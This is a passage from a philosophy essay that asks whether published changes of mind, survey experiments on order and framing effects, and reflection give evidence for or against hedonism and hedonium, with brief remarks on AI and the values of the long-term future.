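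Yudkowsky's best-known change of mind concerned what an AI would do. In the late 1990s, he believed that a machine far more intelligent than people would work out what was right and do it. He later decided that a machine's goals depend on how people design it, and that intelligence alone would not give it the right ones. This gave him a strong reason to worry about which goals people put into an AI, but it didn't settle whether hedonism is true.

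### Which of these changes are evidence?

When a new argument changes someone's mind, the change is about as well justified as the argument. Anyone who understands Sidgwick's point about rational preferences can assess it directly, and learns little more from hearing that it convinced Singer. His change of mind is more informative to people who can't assess the argument, just as a patient might take notice when a good doctor changes a diagnosis. But it tells them less when another researcher has changed their mind in the opposite direction, as has happened here.

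New beliefs about facts can also be good evidence, but only for people whose values depended on the old beliefs. Shlegeris liked hedonism partly because pleasure seemed simple. If Muehlhauser is right about consciousness, everyone who liked hedonism for that reason should like it less. A hedonist who relies on Rawlette's argument has less reason to change, although illusionism causes separate problems for that argument.

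Changes of mind that come from meeting new people or trusting them more are the weakest evidence about value. Shlegeris learnt that some people who hate death are generous, which is not direct evidence about whether death is bad in itself. But learning this could still correct a mistake. Suppose Ana ignored Ben's arguments for the value of friendship because she thought he was only looking after himself. If she finds out that she misjudged him, she should go back and listen to his arguments, but she has no new reason to accept them until she has heard them.

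His trust in Tomasik had a similar weakness. Being right about insects and wild animals is some evidence of good moral judgement, but it doesn't show that only pleasure and pain matter, since a pluralist can worry about insects just as much. The idea that society will eventually agree with Tomasik is also weak support, because the way opinion has moved on animals doesn't show whether it will ever move towards hedonism.

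People may also drift towards the views of those around them without noticing. *Some vaguely clustered opinions on metaethics/metanormativity*, a comment on the EA Forum, observes that effective altruists and members of the LessWrong community often dismiss simple moral theories for trying to "shoehorn the complexity of human values into one box". Shlegeris's change of mind brought him closer to that opinion. He may have had good reasons for the change and also have found it comfortable, and we can't tell from his account how much each influenced him.

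### The changes nobody writes about

Published changes of mind are not a fair sample of all changes. People who think hard about hedonism and keep the same view rarely write an essay about it. People also have more reason to write when they stop believing that it would be right to kill everyone for the sake of hedonium than when they start, because giving up the belief makes a good story and anyone who adopts it has an obvious reason to keep quiet.

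Suppose a community has 1,000 hedonists and 10,000 pluralists. Over ten years, 50 of the hedonists become pluralists and 100 of the pluralists become hedonists. If 40% of those who leave hedonism write about it, but only 10% of those who join do, the public record looks like this:

| | Leave hedonism | Join hedonism |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the original group who change | 5% | 1% |
| People who change | 50 | 100 |
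| Published accounts | 20 | 10 |

Someone who read all the accounts would think that twice as many people had left as had joined, when the reverse was true. Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret. Hedonists were five times as likely to change, which might mean that their view is harder to defend or that people tend to adopt the majority's opinion.

A conversation is a slightly better record than a convert's essay, because it begins before anyone knows how it will end. In Clearer Thinking's *Trying to convince Spencer to be a utilitarian* (2025), the philosopher Tyler John tries to convince the podcast's host, and listeners hear both sides whether or not the host is persuaded. A large collection of such attempts, including the failures, would be more informative than many essays by converts.

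### Fifteen seconds of reflection

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose whom to ask and can report every answer. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether expertise or careful thought protects people's judgments from influences that should make no difference. They questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

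Participants read two stories about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In one, somebody flips a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the other, somebody either pushes a hiker off a footbridge into its path or pulls a lever that drops a person onto the track through a trapdoor. The stories appeared in random order, and participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

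Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each story, with instructions to think of arguments on both sides and consider how they would react to other versions of the story. They took about twice as long as the other participants, typically 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first story.

The order mattered a good deal. Participants rated the switch 3.2 on average when they read about it first and 4.2 when they read about it second. Since 4 is neutral, the same act went from slightly good to slightly bad. The order also affected how many people gave both acts the same rating.

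| Who answered, and about what | Same rating, switch first | Same rating, switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, switch and push | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, switch and trapdoor | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors who specialise in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that philosophers resisted the effect better than other academics. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on such cases did no better either. Specialists in ethics seem to have done worse than other philosophers, but this comparison included only 99 specialists and the difference could be chance.

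Wording had an even larger effect in another part of the study. Participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, while another had a one in four chance of saving all 800. Among philosophers, 32% preferred the gamble when the results were described by how many people would "be saved", and 79% preferred it when the same results were described by how many would "die". The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

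Reflection changed some answers. Among people who had to wait, 39% rated the two boxcar stories the same, compared with 54% of the others. But waiting did not reduce the effect of the stories' order. People who think for longer may therefore reach different conclusions that are just as sensitive to how the question is presented.

Arguments about hedonium often move from case to case, so the order of the cases could matter in the same way. Someone who hears first about Pearce's rock on the far side of the moon, then about empty galaxies, and then about people may find the button easier to accept than someone who starts with the kidnapping of Phoebe. One EA Forum writer reports learning from two thought experiments how much they cared about grand aesthetics. Different cases, or the same cases in a different order, might have led that writer to a different conclusion.

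It is less clear that order can change a whole moral theory. In 2012 Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Between 46% and 62% endorsed it, depending on the order of the earlier questions. In the 2015 study the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who thinks about ethics for years also meets the same cases many times and in many orders. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they are still inclined to believe that enough expertise would help, though they haven't found any evidence of it.

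### Whether slower answers are different answers

A hedonist might say that people who reject hedonium in surveys have answered too quickly. Philosophers make a similar complaint about surveys on other subjects. *On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) tested this complaint in five experiments with just over 1,800 people, using four stories on which most philosophers agree.

In one of them, Wanda looks at a station clock that stopped days ago but happens to show the right time. Most philosophers say she doesn't know what time it is, while many other people say she does. In another, a student called Kate has learnt the date of Queen Elizabeth's death, but goes blank in the exam and hesitantly writes down the right year. More than 80% of participants given no special instructions said she knew the answer, but only about 30% said she believed it. Most philosophers think nobody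 can know something without believing it.

Kneer and colleagues tried four ways of making people think harder. Some participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds, some were told they would earn double for a correct answer, some were told they would have to explain their reasons, and some solved a mathematical puzzle first. Kneer and colleagues count only two differences in 18 comparisons with people who got no such encouragement. Both involved Wanda's clock, and in both the people encouraged to think harder were further from the philosophers' answer. Of these two effects, only that of the money is statistically clear on its own. People who naturally took longer, or who said they enjoyed analytical thinking, gave much the same answers as everybody else.

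A more recent paper, *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026), returns to another of the four stories. The head of a film studio adopts a policy to raise profits and doesn't care how it will affect the quality of the films. People are more willing to say that he knew about the effect if it makes the films worse than if it makes them better. The paper argues against the theory that this pattern is a mistake. It describes three experiments designed to reduce mistakes, for example by presenting both versions at once.

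These results make it less likely that people reject hedonium only because they haven't thought about it for a minute. But none of the four stories is about what is good or right, and moral judgements may change more easily with reflection. Kneer and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people changed their moral assessments of some unusual acts when asked for their most rational and objective judgement. They also mention experiments by Rand and colleagues, who concluded that reflection can make people less cooperative. Shlegeris became more cooperative over several years of reflection, so the effects of a minute's thought may not predict the effects of years of it.

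Some philosophers have a more demanding idea of reflection. Antti Kauppinen thinks it requires a conversation in which someone varies the examples, draws out what follows from each answer and suggests other interpretations. Kneer and colleagues didn't test this, but they reply that philosophers who dismiss survey results by appealing to a special kind of reflection must explain why it matters. That is fair, but Shlegeris's hundred hours with Muehlhauser were much closer to Kauppinen's conversation than to a 60-second delay.

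### Where a person starts

Even perfect reflection might lead people to different places. Consider three claims:

1. Only pleasure is good in itself.
2. A world of hedonium would contain more pleasure than this one.
3. A world of hedonium would be worse than this one.

Anyone who adds up pleasure in the usual way has to reject one of them. If Ana feels surest of the first and Ben of the third, she will give up the third and he will give up the first. Both become consistent without learning anything new, and each can sincerely say that careful thought led them there. Ana may then treat horror at hedonium as a bias to overcome, while Ben treats it as evidence.

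*Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes a range of possible outcomes when people revise their values to fit a better understanding of the world. At one end, the result depends heavily on where each person began. The essay associates this with moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral truths independent of what people value. At the other end, which it associates with moral realism, people who began with very different values end up with similar ones, perhaps because they were all responding to different aspects of the same thing.

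One of its examples compares an egoist, who cares only about their own pleasure, with a hedonistic utilitarian. If both came to share Rawlette's doubts about a lasting self, the egoist might start caring about everyone's pleasure and so come to agree with the utilitarian. Someone who values friendship or beauty could have the same doubts and still disagree with both of them.

Singer told Walker that Parfit worried that if thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about the most basic questions in ethics, there may be no truth for them to find. It distressed Parfit that he could never persuade the philosopher Bernard Williams. He tried to show that three rival moral theories converge, like climbers going up different sides of one mountain. But such agreement would not prove that there are moral truths, because people might just happen to share the same values.

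Carlsmith examines the idea that people should value whatever they would value after ideal reflection. He points out that a person can be improved in many ways. Someone could give Ana more facts, more time, more intelligence or a different group of people to argue with, and the resulting versions of her might disagree about hedonium. She would have to rely on some of her present values to pick one version as the authority. Carlsmith concludes that people sometimes have to choose what to care about, because reflection alone does not settle it.

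Wei Dai is more worried about people who don't want to reflect. Philosophers may enjoy doubting their values, but many other people gain respect in their group by holding the right opinions firmly. If they ask a superintelligent AI to make them more moral, they may partly mean "having fewer doubts about their current moral beliefs". An obedient AI would then make their present values permanent, whatever they were.

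Shlegeris now has a similar concern. In the 2025 podcast, he said that his uncertainty about how good the future will be comes mostly from how humans will decide what to do with it. When he was younger, he expected a very good future if AI didn't kill everyone. He has since thought more about what different countries are likely to want, and he doesn't like much of it.

Greenblatt roughly estimates that the future would score only 10% or 20%, on a scale from a worthless universe to the best possible one, if people keep control of AI and most of the universe's resources belong to countries about as democratic as France. Some of the loss would be due to people who never reflect seriously, and some to people who reflect and still disagree. But Greenblatt defines the best possible universe as the one that would result from Greenblatt's own careful thinking, or from that of whichever group seemed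 most reasonable to Greenblatt, so a committed hedonist would put a different universe at the top of the scale.

One person who discussed these worries with Wei Dai expected reflection to favour utilitronium. They strongly believed that well-being is objective and measurable, and that nobody has a separate self that continues through time. If all this is true, even a selfish person should want the universe to become utilitronium. They thought people might begin with private utopias and gradually come to want utilitronium, either because a trustworthy AI explained the argument or because it let them experience a little of what utilitronium feels like.

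People would learn more about bliss from a taste of it than from Carlsmith's description, provided they could remember it afterwards. But they might then want bliss above everything else, as can happen with heroin, without having learnt that nothing else is good. If a single taste made everyone want to press the button, a hedonist would say that they now understood what was at stake, while a pluralist would say that the taste had only changed what they wanted.
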